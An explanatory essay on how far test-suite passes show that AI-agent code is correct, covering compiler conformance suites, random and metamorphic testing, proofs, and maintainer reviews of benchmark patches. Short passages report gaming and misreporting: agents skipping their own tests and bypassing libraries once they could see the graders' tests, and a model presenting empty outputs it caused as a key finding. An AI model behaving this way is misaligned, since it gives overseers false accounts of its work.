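Visible tests can also clarify requirements by showing the agent which function name or error message the grader checks for. Test-driven development relies on the same kind of feedback, although in that case the developer usually writes the tests.

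Access to the tests can also lead an agent to skip other work. When Claude worked without the tests, all three of its libraries included its own unit tests and the file needed to publish the package. None of its six later deliveries included either, not even the four in which the demo used the library properly.

### What held-out tests catch

A held-out suite provides independent evidence even when the agent can see other tests. If the 50 wrong attempts have a 64% chance of producing a version that passes the visible tests, and that version has an independent 2% chance of passing the held-out suite, the chance of accepting wrong code falls to about 1.3%. Held-out tests therefore work well against lucky attempts, as they do against stored answers.

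That calculation assumes that passing one suite doesn't make passing the other more likely, but the two suites may miss the same bugs, especially if they come from the same pool, as in MirrorCode. The cache with the special rule for reads would pass any held-out test of five calls or fewer, even one with different key names. Only a longer sequence with a failed read just before the put would catch it. SpecBench's combined-feature tests and the second suites in Smith and colleagues' study found so many failures because they were different kinds of tests from those the agents or tools had worked with.

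Held-out tests that ran through the same demos wouldn't have exposed the bypassed libraries either. A held-out suite also loses its independence if people use it repeatedly. If a developer submits 50 versions and keeps the one with the best held-out score, the 64% calculation applies again, even if no agent ever sees a test. The grader therefore has to either write new tests or limit how often anyone can learn the score.

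Graders can reasonably show the agent the tests that settle details the specification leaves open, such as names and error messages, and hold out only the tests of behaviour the specification determines.

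## What has a pass meant for compilers and other standard software?

Long before AI agents, companies wrote large programs from published specifications, and customers accepted them based on test suite results. The specification was usually a standard, such as the definition of a programming language. Many of the programs were compilers, which translate source code into instructions a processor can run. A conformance suite is a set of tests that checks whether an implementation follows a standard.

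### Ada's certificate

The US Department of Defense required "validated" compilers for defence programs written in Ada. From 1983, a compiler had to pass a test suite that a certification body under the department produced and maintained. The department handed this work to the private sector in 1998, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Programming languages — Ada* (1999) standardized the existing practice.

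Compiler vendors could see all the tests, because the standard makes the suite available to anyone for the cost of copying and shipping. A vendor first runs the tests on its own compiler and can fix any failures. Staff from an independent laboratory then watch a complete run of their own copy of the suite, and every test has to show conformity. This run confirms that the vendor's results are genuine, but it isn't a held-out test.

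The suite also includes illegal programs, which the compiler has to reject. Without them, a compiler that accepted almost anything could pass.

In May 1995, Texas Instruments earned a certificate for its Ada compiler for the F-16's mission computer. The Ada Validation Facility's *Ada Compiler Validation Summary Report* (1995) on this compiler accounts for all 4,170 tests in the suite. The compiler passed all 3,558 tests that applied to it. Another 508 did not apply, about half of them because the compiler didn't support external files. The certification body had withdrawn the remaining 104 because they were faulty.

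The same document defines "compliance" as the ability to pass a version of the suite, and "conformity" as the fulfilment of all specified requirements. A certificate directly establishes only compliance, which concerns the tests that were run, whereas conformity concerns every permitted input. ISO/IEC state that certification means only that "no evidence of non-conformity was found during the certification process". A certificate also applies to a named version of the compiler on named computers, and it expires, as the F-16 compiler's did in March 1998.

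Vendors who know the tests could write code that gives correct results only on those tests. As a partial safeguard, a company representative signed a declaration that the company knew of no deliberate deviation from the standard. This gave customers someone to hold responsible for cheating that the tests missed.

The word "validated" could still mislead customers who didn't read closely. In late 1995 the suite was moving to a new version of the language, Ada 95, and a compiler could be validated on the basic tests alone, most of which came from the older suite. The Ada Validation Facility's *Ada Compiler Validation Summary Report* (1995) for another compiler, AdaMagic, includes a declaration that makes an exception for omitted features. Customers had to read the certificate's attachment to learn how a compiler had done on the new parts of the language.

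Randy Brukardt, who prepared a later version of the suite, wrote that it is meant for formal conformity assessment and is "NOT about finding bugs in compilers", although it does find some.

### Java's rules beyond the tests

Each Java technology has a specification, a reference implementation and a compatibility kit, which contains tests and the tools to run them. Sun Microsystems, the company behind Java, usually wrote the tests, according to its *TCK Development Guidelines* (2001). Implementers ran them on their own products and told Sun when the products passed. No laboratory supervised the testing, though Sun could audit the results.

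By 2008 the test kit for the main edition of Java had 120,000 test cases. Java Community Process' *Platform Compatibility Requirements* (2008) states that a product that fails even one of them is not compatible, and neither is a product that passes them all but breaks another rule. One rule requires everything in the specification to work as specified, even if no test checks it. Another requires a product to pass in every configuration that users can select, with a few exceptions. This stops a vendor from passing in a mode that checks for errors and then selling a faster mode that skips those checks. The Ada procedure was weaker here, because the laboratory tested a compiler with only one group of settings.

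The Java Community Process's *Spec Lead Guide* tells people who produce a test kit to list the specification's individual requirements, then report what share of them the tests check and how thoroughly. Benchmark suites usually lack such a list. The guide acknowledges that nobody can completely test a specification of any real size, and it advises concentrating on the places where mistakes would do the most harm or where implementers might be tempted to cheat. It says a good kit takes nearly as much effort as the reference implementation. Even a good kit doesn't test speed, security or robustness unless the specification covers them.

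Implementers also needed a licence for the kit. Rashid (2010) reported that the Apache Software Foundation was threatening to leave Java's governing body because Oracle, which by then controlled Java, had refused to license the kit for Harmony. Harmony was an independently written, open-source version of Java, much like the rewrites that benchmarks ask for. Without the licence, its developers couldn't demonstrate compatibility under the official rules, however good their code was. According to OpenJDK's *Gaining Access to the JCK*, the kit is now free for people who build on OpenJDK's code or contribute to the project, but this excludes implementations of Java written from scratch.

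### A suite without a certificate

TC39, a committee of the standards body Ecma International, writes the JavaScript standard. Its conformance suite, Test262, is public, and anyone can contribute tests. The first tests came from the browser makers Google and Microsoft, according to Ecma International's *ECMAScript Test Suite* (2016). Implementers use the suite to find where their code departs from the standard, and passing it earns no certificate.

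Test262 had about 23,700 test files in September 2016. TC39's *Test262* reports more than 50,000 by May 2025. The suite grew partly because a new language feature needs tests before it can enter the standard. A claim to pass Test262 therefore means little without a date. TC39 still doesn't consider the coverage complete.

If a test disagrees with the standard, the standard prevails. In ProgramBench and MirrorCode, by contrast, the original program's behaviour settles what is correct.

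### Random programs against production compilers

Developers test compilers mainly with fixed suites. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) showed how much such suites can miss in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. (This is a different Yang from the one behind ProgramBench.) They built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. They compiled the same program with several compilers and compared the numbers printed, a method called differential testing.

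Csmith avoids the legitimate differences that McKeeman found, because it generates programs with a single correct result. The C standard of the time listed 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, where anything may happen, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler has a choice. The results of Csmith's programs don't depend on any of them.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 new bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. For example, the version of GCC that shipped with one release of Ubuntu Linux compiled a comparison so that 1 came out greater than 255.

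These counts don't give an error rate for conformance certificates, because they come from C compilers, not certified Ada or Java products, and because Csmith tests for different faults than conformance suites do. Commercial C suites mainly check that a compiler supports what the standard requires. Csmith mostly tests the stage that rearranges code to make it faster and is poor at finding missing features, so a compiler could do well on one and badly on the other.

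The random programs also hardly increased coverage of GCC's and LLVM's own code beyond that of the existing test suites. They found bugs by running the same lines in unusual combinations.

Reporting the bugs seems to have helped. On a million random programs, LLVM 1.9 produced wrong code about 0.2% of the time, and LLVM 2.8 about 0.0002%. But LLVM's developers had been fixing the faults that Csmith found, so Csmith had become something like a visible test suite for them. The improvement on other kinds of code may have been smaller.

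Knight and Leveson's students shared mistakes, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, so a majority vote reliably identified the faulty compiler. Yang's team suggests this is because most of the bugs involve a compiler's internal representation of the program, which varies a lot between compilers.

### The compiler with proofs

One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, which had computer-checked proofs that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Csmith also found bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code, but only in the parts without proofs. Six were in the front end, which reads the source program. One of these made the compiled program treat -1 <= (1 && x) as false. The comparison is always true, because the part in brackets is always 0 or 1.

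Two more bugs came from the specification behind the proofs. CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor left out a size limit on a number inside an instruction, so the compiler could generate a number too large to fit. The assembler, which runs after the compiler, caught the error.

CompCert's main developer then extended the proofs to cover more of the front end. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code bugs, after about six years of processor time. The optimisation bugs found in every other compiler had never appeared in CompCert. This is still the result of finite testing, but Csmith had found wrong-code bugs in each of the commercial compilers within hours.

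### A C compiler by sixteen agents

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 agents running the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model wrote a compiler in early 2026. They produced about 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, without internet access, for just under $20,000. Carlini supplied existing compiler test suites and build scripts for real projects, and added tests after noticing new kinds of mistakes.

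The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites, including GCC's "torture" tests, which are programs meant to be hard on compilers. The result is impressive, but it would not have earned an Ada or Java certificate. A 99% pass rate on a suite of 120,000 tests leaves 1,200 failures.

The agents also tested the compiler on real software. It can build the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, the video tool FFmpeg, the game Doom, and a version of the Linux kernel that starts on three families of processor. The kernel was difficult for a team because it is one huge test, and all 16 agents kept running into the same bug. Carlini therefore used GCC as a reference implementation. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had built, and further runs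 could narrow it down. Some faults appeared only when two particular files both came from the new compiler, so testing each file separately would have missed them.

Carlini is frank about the limits:

- To start Linux on x86 processors, the compiler relies on GCC for one early stage. Its own code for that stage takes up more than 60 kilobytes, and the limit is 32.
- Its assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, still had bugs, so the demonstration used GCC's.
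- The programs it produces are less efficient than GCC's with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.
- It builds many projects but not all, and can't yet replace an ordinary compiler.

New features and bug fixes also frequently broke features that had worked, and Carlini couldn't fully solve this. Carlini warns that with autonomous development "it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done".

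Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reviewed the compiler's code and was generally impressed, according to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026). The compiler is probably the same Opus 4.6 one that failed some of SpecBench's held-out tests by accepting invalid programs. Building Linux can't expose that fault, because a working project contains almost no invalid code for the compiler to reject. Ada's test suite included tests for this fault in the 1980s.

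### Appeals, expiry dates and bug reports

An all-or-nothing rule is workable only if somebody can remove bad tests, such as the 104 in the F-16 suite. Under the ISO/IEC standard, anyone can challenge a test. The authority in charge then upholds, changes or withdraws the test, and publishes lists of those it has changed or withdrawn. Java implementers can appeal on the grounds that a test has a bug, that the specification contradicts itself, or that the test favours one implementation. The last ground covers many overspecified tests. A successful appeal removes the test for everybody, so no vendor gets a private exemption.

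New tests seem to need an appeals process most. In the Ada suite for the transition to Ada 95, the certification body withdrew about 7% of the basic tests, which were mostly old, but 17 of the 27 tests for the new predefined libraries. Nearly all the tests that agents wrote for ProgramBench are new in the sense that no vendor with money at stake has spent years disputing them. Benchmark designers could run a similar appeals process fairly easily, because regrading stored programs takes only computing time.

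Appeals correct false rejects. False accepts come to light through use and further testing, so a certificate has to be open to revision. Under the Ada standard, a vendor could extend a certificate to closely related compilers without another witnessed run. If an outsider showed that one of those compilers did not conform, the authority had to remove or correct its public record of the certification.

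Suppose the two-key cache went through such a programme. The first version of the suite contains only the test with three puts, so the cache that ignores reads earns a certificate. The certificate is accurate, because that cache agrees with the specification on the test the laboratory ran. A user then reports that the cache dropped a key they had just read. The maintainers add the test `put a, put b, get a, put c, get a` to the second version of the suite, and the vendor has to fix the cache before renewing the certificate.

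## Which further checks would support a stronger claim?

The vendor in that example learned of the fault from a user. A customer whose code has already passed the tests can look for such faults earlier. The main options, roughly from least to most effort, are random tests of a stated property, comparisons between related runs, new tests by someone who has not seen the code, and a machine-checked proof.

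### Random tests of a property

In property-based testing, the tester writes a condition that should hold on every permitted input and a generator that produces random inputs. Hughes describes this in *How to Specify it!* as testing against a specification instead of a set of examples. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) presents the method's classic tool, which tries each condition on 100 random inputs by default and prints the first input that fails.

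The strongest property for the two-key cache is that it returns the same results as the list in the specification on any sequence of calls. The list is slower than a real cache but simple enough to check by eye. The generator might produce 20 calls at a time, choosing put or get and a key at random for each.

The chance that random tests find a fault depends heavily on the range of keys. With three keys, a random 20-call sequence exposes the wrong cache, in which get doesn't move the pair to the back, about 19% of the time, so a hundred runs will practically always find the fault. One of the generators in Claessen and Hughes's paper picks whole numbers from −20 to 20. With those 41 numbers as keys, most reads find nothing, so the rate drops to about 0.6%, and 100 runs miss the fault slightly more often than not. The message "passed 100 tests" doesn't show which range was used.

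Claessen and Hughes ran into this problem themselves when they tested a program for unification, which fills in the variables in two expressions to make them identical. The program passed every property, but in over 95% of the relevant cases one expression was just a variable, which makes the task trivial. A better generator reduced that share to between 20% and 25%. QuickCheck can count the trivial cases, so a customer should ask for that count along with the number of passes.

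A failing random sequence usually includes calls that have nothing to do with the fault. Suppose the generator produces these nine:

get c, put a, put b, get b, get a, get c, put c, put c, get a

The final call should return a's value, but the faulty cache signals an error. The tool then shrinks the sequence by deleting one call at a time and keeping each deletion that leaves the sequence failing. It can remove both reads of c, the read of b and one of the two puts of c. That leaves put a, put b, get a, put c, get a, and no shorter sequence exposes this fault. Claessen and Hughes credit an early version of shrinking to Andy Gill, a user who extended QuickCheck to look for smaller failing inputs.

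The 95% bound of one failure in a million after three million clean runs applies only to sequences from that generator. Claessen and Hughes point out that nobody knows how future programs will use reusable code, so a tester can't match the generator to real use. A sequence of 20 calls also can't overflow the 32-bit stamp in the earlier example, which takes 4.3 billion calls.

The property can be wrong too. In the unification study, QuickCheck found no bugs in the program but found one in the specification. Claessen and Hughes had assumed that applying a substitution twice gives the same result as applying it once, which isn't true of circular substitutions.

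### Comparing related runs

Sometimes a tester has no simple model to compare the program with. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path through a network. On a large network, a tester can't easily tell whether the answer is right. But if every connection works in both directions, the shortest path from x to y must be as long as the one from y to x. The tester can therefore swap the two ends and run the program again, and if the lengths differ, the program has a fault.

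Metamorphic testing applies this idea to other software. The tester takes an existing test, changes its input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, and compares the two runs. Three such relations follow from the cache's specification, and the table shows whether they can expose three faulty caches. The second cache has the special rule described earlier, that a put right after a successful read never discards the key just read.

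| Change to the sequence that should not affect later results | Cache that ignores reads | Cache with the special rule | Cache that never discards anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the keys consistently | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Insert a read that signals an error | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Replace a successful read with a put of the value it returned | Caught | Caught | Missed |

To catch the cache that ignores reads, the tester can first run put a, put b, get a, put c, get a. The last call signals an error. If the tester replaces the first get with a put of the same value, the last call returns a's value. The two results should match, so the tester can tell that the cache is faulty without knowing which result is right. Renaming the keys misses all three faults here, but it would catch code that checks for the key names used in a visible test.

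None of the three relations catches the cache that never discards anything, because it is consistently wrong. The tester would need to check the cache's size separately.

*How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014) measured how close a few metamorphic relations come to a full oracle. Students who had never used metamorphic testing proposed 99 relations for five small Java programs. The researchers planted faults in the programs and compared the relations with random testing that detected only crashes and random testing that had a full oracle. Depending on the program, an average of three to six relations closed 90% of the gap between the two.

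Of the 99 relations, 19 closed at least 90% of the gap on their own, while 14 closed less than 10%. The relations also exposed three real faults in the published code for two of the programs. The programs were short algorithms with clear specifications, so a large library might need many more relations.

### New tests by someone who has not seen the code

Properties and relations help only if somebody thinks of the right ones, so a customer can ask a second person, or another AI model, to write tests from the specification.

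Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured how much the specification helps. Two Claude models wrote 48 drafts of eight small Python functions from short requests, and 30 of the drafts had bugs. One of these models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote tests without seeing the code. It wrote the same number of tests for a function in each of these conditions:

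| What the test writer had | Buggy drafts caught |
|---|---|
| The request | 0 of 30 |
| The request, and an instruction to plan which behaviours to cover | 2 of 30 |
| The request, and an instruction to test edge cases and invalid input | 18 of 30 |
| The specification as a paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| The specification as a list of rules, with one test per rule | 30 of 30 |

The specification clearly helped more than a plan for coverage or general advice about edge cases. But this comparison favours it, because the models wrote the drafts from requests that left out some of the rules, which the test writer with the specification had. An agent that writes a library from full documentation has the rules from the start, so the benefit could be smaller. Haeri and Ghelichi also tried eight algorithmic tasks with complete descriptions, and the drafts had no bugs to catch. When they removed the rules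 about invalid input from the specification, the number of drafts caught fell from 30 to 6.

The specification also kept tests from rejecting correct code. On three trickier tasks, tests from the writer with only general advice did this 33% of the time, compared with 0% for tests from the writer with the rules. One task called for a function that turns positive whole numbers into spreadsheet column names, and the writer without the rules assumed that zero must cause an error. Property-based tests written from the request caught 28 of the 30 buggy drafts, but two of the 15 sets of tests wrongly required the program to reject "IIII" as a Roman numeral.

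A tester who knows the right rule can still choose an input that doesn't reveal the fault. One test of the rule that a size must be at least 1 used 0, which the faulty code handled correctly, but the code failed on −1. In the cache, a tester who knows that a read protects a key will still miss the fault if they read the newer key.

AI agents are an easy source of second opinions, but the results in *SpecGuardBench* are a reason not to show them the code. Four agents wrote checks for 291 tasks and could read an existing implementation. To count as faithful, the checks had to reject a faulty version that passed the project's own tests, and accept both the correct original and at least one valid alternative. No agent wrote faithful checks for more than 63% of the tasks. The agents caught the faulty version on 65% to 82% of tasks and rejected valid code on 15% to 27%.

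The researchers then reran 100 of the tasks and showed the agents the faulty version as the existing implementation. They told the agents to follow the requirement and not the code, but the share of tasks with fully correct checks still fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 caught the faulty version on 33 of the tasks, down from 66, and its checks rejected the correct original on 31, up from 4. A tester who can read the code may therefore copy its faults into the tests.

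Hiding the code doesn't prevent mistakes that the tester and the programmer share, and these are probably more likely if the same model does both jobs.

### A machine-checked proof

All of these checks test a finite number of inputs, but a proof can cover every permitted input. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the programmer states the requirement as a theorem and writes a proof, and the software checks every step. For the cache, the theorem is that its results match those of the specification's list on every sequence of calls.

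Suppose the cache stamps each entry with the number of the last call that used it. The proof could go as follows:

1. State how the cache relates to the list: sorting its entries by stamp gives the list.
2. Show that this is true when both are empty.
3. Show that if it is true before a put or get, both versions return the same result and it is still true afterwards.

By induction, the results match after any number of calls, so there is no need to assume that code which works on short sequences also works on long ones (a regularity hypothesis). For the cache that ignores reads, the third step fails at `get`, because the list moves the pair and the cache doesn't. With 32-bit stamps, it fails when the stamp returns to zero.

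In *P3*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can write code and proofs like these for real libraries. Their benchmark, Lean4Commit0, covers 108 open-source libraries, 65 of them in Python. An automated pipeline selected a few core functions from each library and expressed their expected behaviour in Lean. The agents had to write 511 pieces of code and prove 519 theorems without changing the theorems. They had $30 and three hours per library, and a library counted as solved only if Lean accepted all the code and proofs for it.

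Claude Opus 4.7 with the best method solved 24 libraries (22.2%), the highest rate among the combinations of four models and three methods. The lowest rate was 9.3%. Each combination ran only once, and newer models would probably do better.

The best method plans the program and its proof together. For instance, a program that finds the largest number in a list can compare the first number with the largest of the rest, and the proof follows the same steps. A program that goes through the list and keeps the largest number so far is just as correct, but its proof is harder because it also needs a general statement about that running maximum, which isn't in the specification. Opus 4.7's solve rate was 22.2% when it planned both together, compared with 17.6% when it wrote the program first and then proved it correct.

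A solved task doesn't certify the original Python library. The proof applies to new Lean code for a few of its functions.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof establishes only what its theorem states. The cache that ignores reads discards the wrong key, but Lean would still accept a proof that this cache never holds more than two keys.

Li and colleagues screened their theorems for such gaps. They checked that each library's original behaviour satisfied the theorems on its test inputs. They also deliberately altered the behaviour and found that the theorems ruled out 98.6% of the altered versions. Finally, they used a language model to look for trivial statements.

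The theorems for one of the paper's own examples still have a gap. Fabric, a Python tool for running commands on other computers, has settings with different priorities. The first of two theorems requires that after code sets a value at any priority, reading it returns that value. The second requires a higher-priority value to replace an earlier, lower-priority one, which follows from the first because the higher-priority value is also the latest. Code that ignores priorities and always returns the latest value therefore satisfies both theorems. Code that keeps a high-priority value when a lower-priority one arrives later violates the first.

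A theorem may also leave out speed. Li and colleagues gave agents separate instructions about algorithms, because code can satisfy a formal specification and still be too slow to be practical.

The proved code also depends on software that nobody has proved correct. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data on several computers. They found 16 bugs:

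- **Connecting code (11 bugs).** This code links the proved part to the network and the disk. Verdi's version assumed that a single read from the network would return a whole request, and the server could crash when it returned only part of one.
- **Specifications (2 bugs).** IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn off the code that ignores duplicates, and the system still passed verification. The developers said they knew about this omission and disputed that it was a bug.
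- **Verification tools (3 bugs).** If the program that searches for proofs crashed, one of IronFleet's tools reported success anyway, even for a program that asserted something false.

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in the proved protocols, the rules that keep copies of the data consistent. Systems without proofs often have bugs in their protocols, so the proofs seem to have worked where they applied, as they did in the compiler CompCert. But code generated from a proved program caused one server crash. When one copy fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the code ran out of stack memory, which the proof didn't cover.

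Testing can find many of these remaining faults. Fonseca and colleagues' tools, which tested only the unproved parts and their connections to the rest, detected 13 of the 16 bugs. A customer with a proved cache could test what happens when two parts of a program call `put` at the same time, because the list specification assumes one call at a time.

The table gives the strongest sentence that each kind of evidence supports, assuming that the cache passes every check.

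| Evidence | Strongest sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| A pass on visible tests | The cache gives acceptable results on these tests. |
| A pass on held-out tests from the same pool | The cache also gives acceptable results on similar tests that the agent never saw. |
| Three million random sequences that match the list | On sequences from this generator, the cache differs from the list less than about once in a million (a 95% bound). |
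| Related runs that agree | The cache obeys these relations on the sequences tried, whether or not its results are right. |
| New tests written from the specification | Someone who had not seen the code tested every listed requirement and found no violation. |
| A machine-checked proof | The proved code meets the formal specification on every permitted sequence, provided the tools and the surrounding software behave as the proof assumes. |

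## Does a high score measure skill at software engineering?

Every sentence in that table is about a cache, not the agent that wrote it. Yet people mostly read benchmark scores as evidence about the agent, especially about whether it could do a software engineer's job. Whether the code is correct and whether the agent is a capable engineer are separate questions. An agent may write a correct cache because it remembers one from its training data, and a capable engineer may fail a task because a test demands an error message that nobody mentioned.

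Benchmark validity is how far a score supports the claim people draw from it. If the claim is about an ability, which nobody can observe directly, the benchmark needs construct validity, which means that it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of traits such as intelligence. A test can lack construct validity because it leaves out part of the ability, or because its scores depend on something else, such as memory of the answers. One way to check is to compare the scores with another measure of the same ability. For coding agents, an obvious choice is the judgement of people who would have to use and maintain the code.

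### Passing patches that maintainers would send back

METR's *Research Update* (2025) makes this comparison on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests, which it couldn't see, 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 issues and found none that the project could merge (add to its code) without more work.

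Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two were hard to read or maintain. One didn't implement the core function correctly, so it was a false accept. The reviewers estimated that the four would each take 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on an average issue. These figures are very rough, because there were so few patches and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects. Both projects also have stricter standards than most software.

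METR (2026) ran a larger study in which four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and they didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have merged only 68% of the human-written ones.

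METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34% becomes 50%. The adjusted merge rates were still 24 percentage points below test scores on average, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it ignored the project's conventions. Patches rejected for the first two reasons are false accepts, which better tests could catch. The tests weren't designed to measure code quality, which is also part of engineering.

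METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of better work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise a patch after review, and better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. The maintainers may have recognised human patches that were already in their projects, which would have favoured the humans, but they also overlooked missing tests, the most common fault in the 2025 study, which favoured the agents. Merge rates seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that had been the best of their time.

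### Top scores, but not an employee's standard

Epoch AI's studies cover newer models but a broader range of work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a round in October 2026 in which six models each had one attempt at 11 tasks from the organisation's own work, including graphic design, research planning and building interactive data tools. The models got about as much context as a new employee would.

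The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count that as failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back any of this work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.

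The next round, in November, included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard. Two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, lead Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. So even the highest score on the index doesn't show that a model can do this work as well as an employee.

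These rounds had few tasks, most of which weren't programming, and used one organisation's standards. The October models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, so the gap may be smaller for software. Epoch AI had also made the set harder by dropping a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

### Most of the program in one file

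Library benchmarks could in principle test design, because the agent has to plan a whole program. Commit0 barely tests it, because the agent fills in functions that someone else has named and arranged. Yang and colleagues make this objection to benchmarks that provide such a skeleton. To study the designs that agents choose for themselves, they took 207 rebuilt programs from ProgramBench, each of which passed at least 75% of its tests, and compared them with the originals.

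The median rebuilt program had three files, compared with 15 for the median original. Two thirds of the rebuilt programs had a shallower folder structure than the original. Yang and colleagues examined four models more closely. These models wrote 10% to 29% as many functions as the original developers, and their functions were 8% to 62% longer on average.

Engineers usually divide a large program into parts so that they can change one without rereading the rest. That makes a single long file a bad sign, but the study didn't test whether these programs were harder to change. They were also much shorter than the originals (a median of 1,173 lines against 3,068), perhaps partly because some features were missing. The originals were mature projects, with a median age of nearly eight years and 22 contributors. A one-file program of a thousand lines may be reasonable if nobody plans to extend it.

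The design doesn't affect the score, because a test that runs a command gets the same output whether the code is in one file or fifteen. ProgramBench also doesn't measure speed or memory use. Someone could write a cache that keeps its entries in a plain list and searches the list on every call. Users wouldn't notice if the cache had room for only two keys, but with room for a million it might be slower than fetching the data again, and it would still return the right results. A benchmark could test the design more directly by requiring a new feature later and measuring how much work it took to add.

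### Remembering the original

Commit0, ProgramBench and MirrorCode all use published software, so models have probably seen the source code in training. Remembering the source doesn't make an agent's code less correct, but it matters a lot for judging the agent's skill, because the agent may do much worse on a program it has never seen. OpenAI calls SWE-bench Verified "increasingly contaminated" for this reason.

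Zhao and colleagues looked for copying in Commit0 by counting the runs of ten consecutive tokens that each function written by Claude shared with the original. Functions were either almost entirely the same as the originals or very different, and the identical ones tended to be short. The check can rule out word-for-word copying of most long functions, but an agent could still remember how the original works and write it differently, because renaming one variable breaks every run that contains it. A match on a short function doesn't prove the agent remembered it, since there may be only one natural way to write it.

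Zhao and colleagues concluded that memorisation wasn't a major factor, partly because the models passed so few tests. That argument was fair in 2024, but it doesn't apply to a model that passes nearly all of them.

Epoch AI screened the MirrorCode programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. So memorisation, as far as the screen can detect it, was neither necessary nor sufficient for rebuilding a program. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation didn't dominate the results but can't rule out that it contributed. Estimating how much, if at all, it contributed would require comparing solve rates on memorised and unfamiliar programs of similar difficulty.

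Yang and colleagues required agents to use a different programming language from the original program's, so that they couldn't copy its code from memory. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored noticeably lower, three GPT models scored 4.2 points higher, and the rest hardly changed. The result is hard to interpret because the rule also pushed agents towards Python, which may have suited some of them better, and because an agent can translate code it remembers. Testing agents on programs that were never published, or were written after the model's training data ends, would give clearer evidence.

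### Building something nobody has built

An agent that rebuilds a program has an advantage over an engineer who builds a new one, even if the agent has no memory of the source code, because somebody has already decided what the program should do. MirrorCode's specification is precise because the agent can run the original program to find out, for example, what happens when a key is absent.

A customer who wants a new cache may not know the answer, or even which rule for discarding entries they need. The earlier user who read three items in rotation needed a different rule. An engineer would find out which rule fits by asking how the program uses its data, and might then advise against a cache. A benchmark that specifies "least recently used" doesn't test that part of the job.

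There is still a good case that much of the skill transfers. To rebuild a large program, an agent has to organise thousands of lines of code, keep them consistent, find its own bugs and work out which experiments will reveal how the original program behaves. Yang and colleagues compare running that program to asking a product manager what should happen in a particular case. Some real jobs also closely resemble the benchmark, such as moving an old system to a new language or writing a compatible replacement for a library.

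METR's 2025 study provides a little direct evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 38% on real issues that took people 1.3 hours, close to its estimated 50% on METR's separate set of test tasks that take about an hour. So the ability to make code do what a description requires seems to have carried over from artificial tasks to real projects, although with a margin of error of 19 points, the difference could be large. The agent fell short on documentation, formatting and tests.

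On this evidence, a high score on a library benchmark is a reasonable sign that an agent can implement precisely specified behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that the agent can decide what to build or write code that other people will want to maintain.

### Correcting a score for both kinds of error

Even the narrower claim, about how many of the agent's programs are correct, needs an adjustment for false accepts and false rejects. Let s be the observed pass rate, a the share of wrong programs that pass, r the share of correct programs that fail, and c the true share of correct programs. The passes consist of correct programs that the tests accept and wrong ones that slip through:

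s = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a, so **c = (s − a) / (1 − a − r)**.

Suppose that an agent scores 60%, and that the tests accept 20% of wrong programs and reject 10% of correct ones. The estimate is (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.10) = 57%. For 1,000 programs, the numbers are:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 514 | 57 | 571 |
| Wrong | 86 | 343 | 429 |
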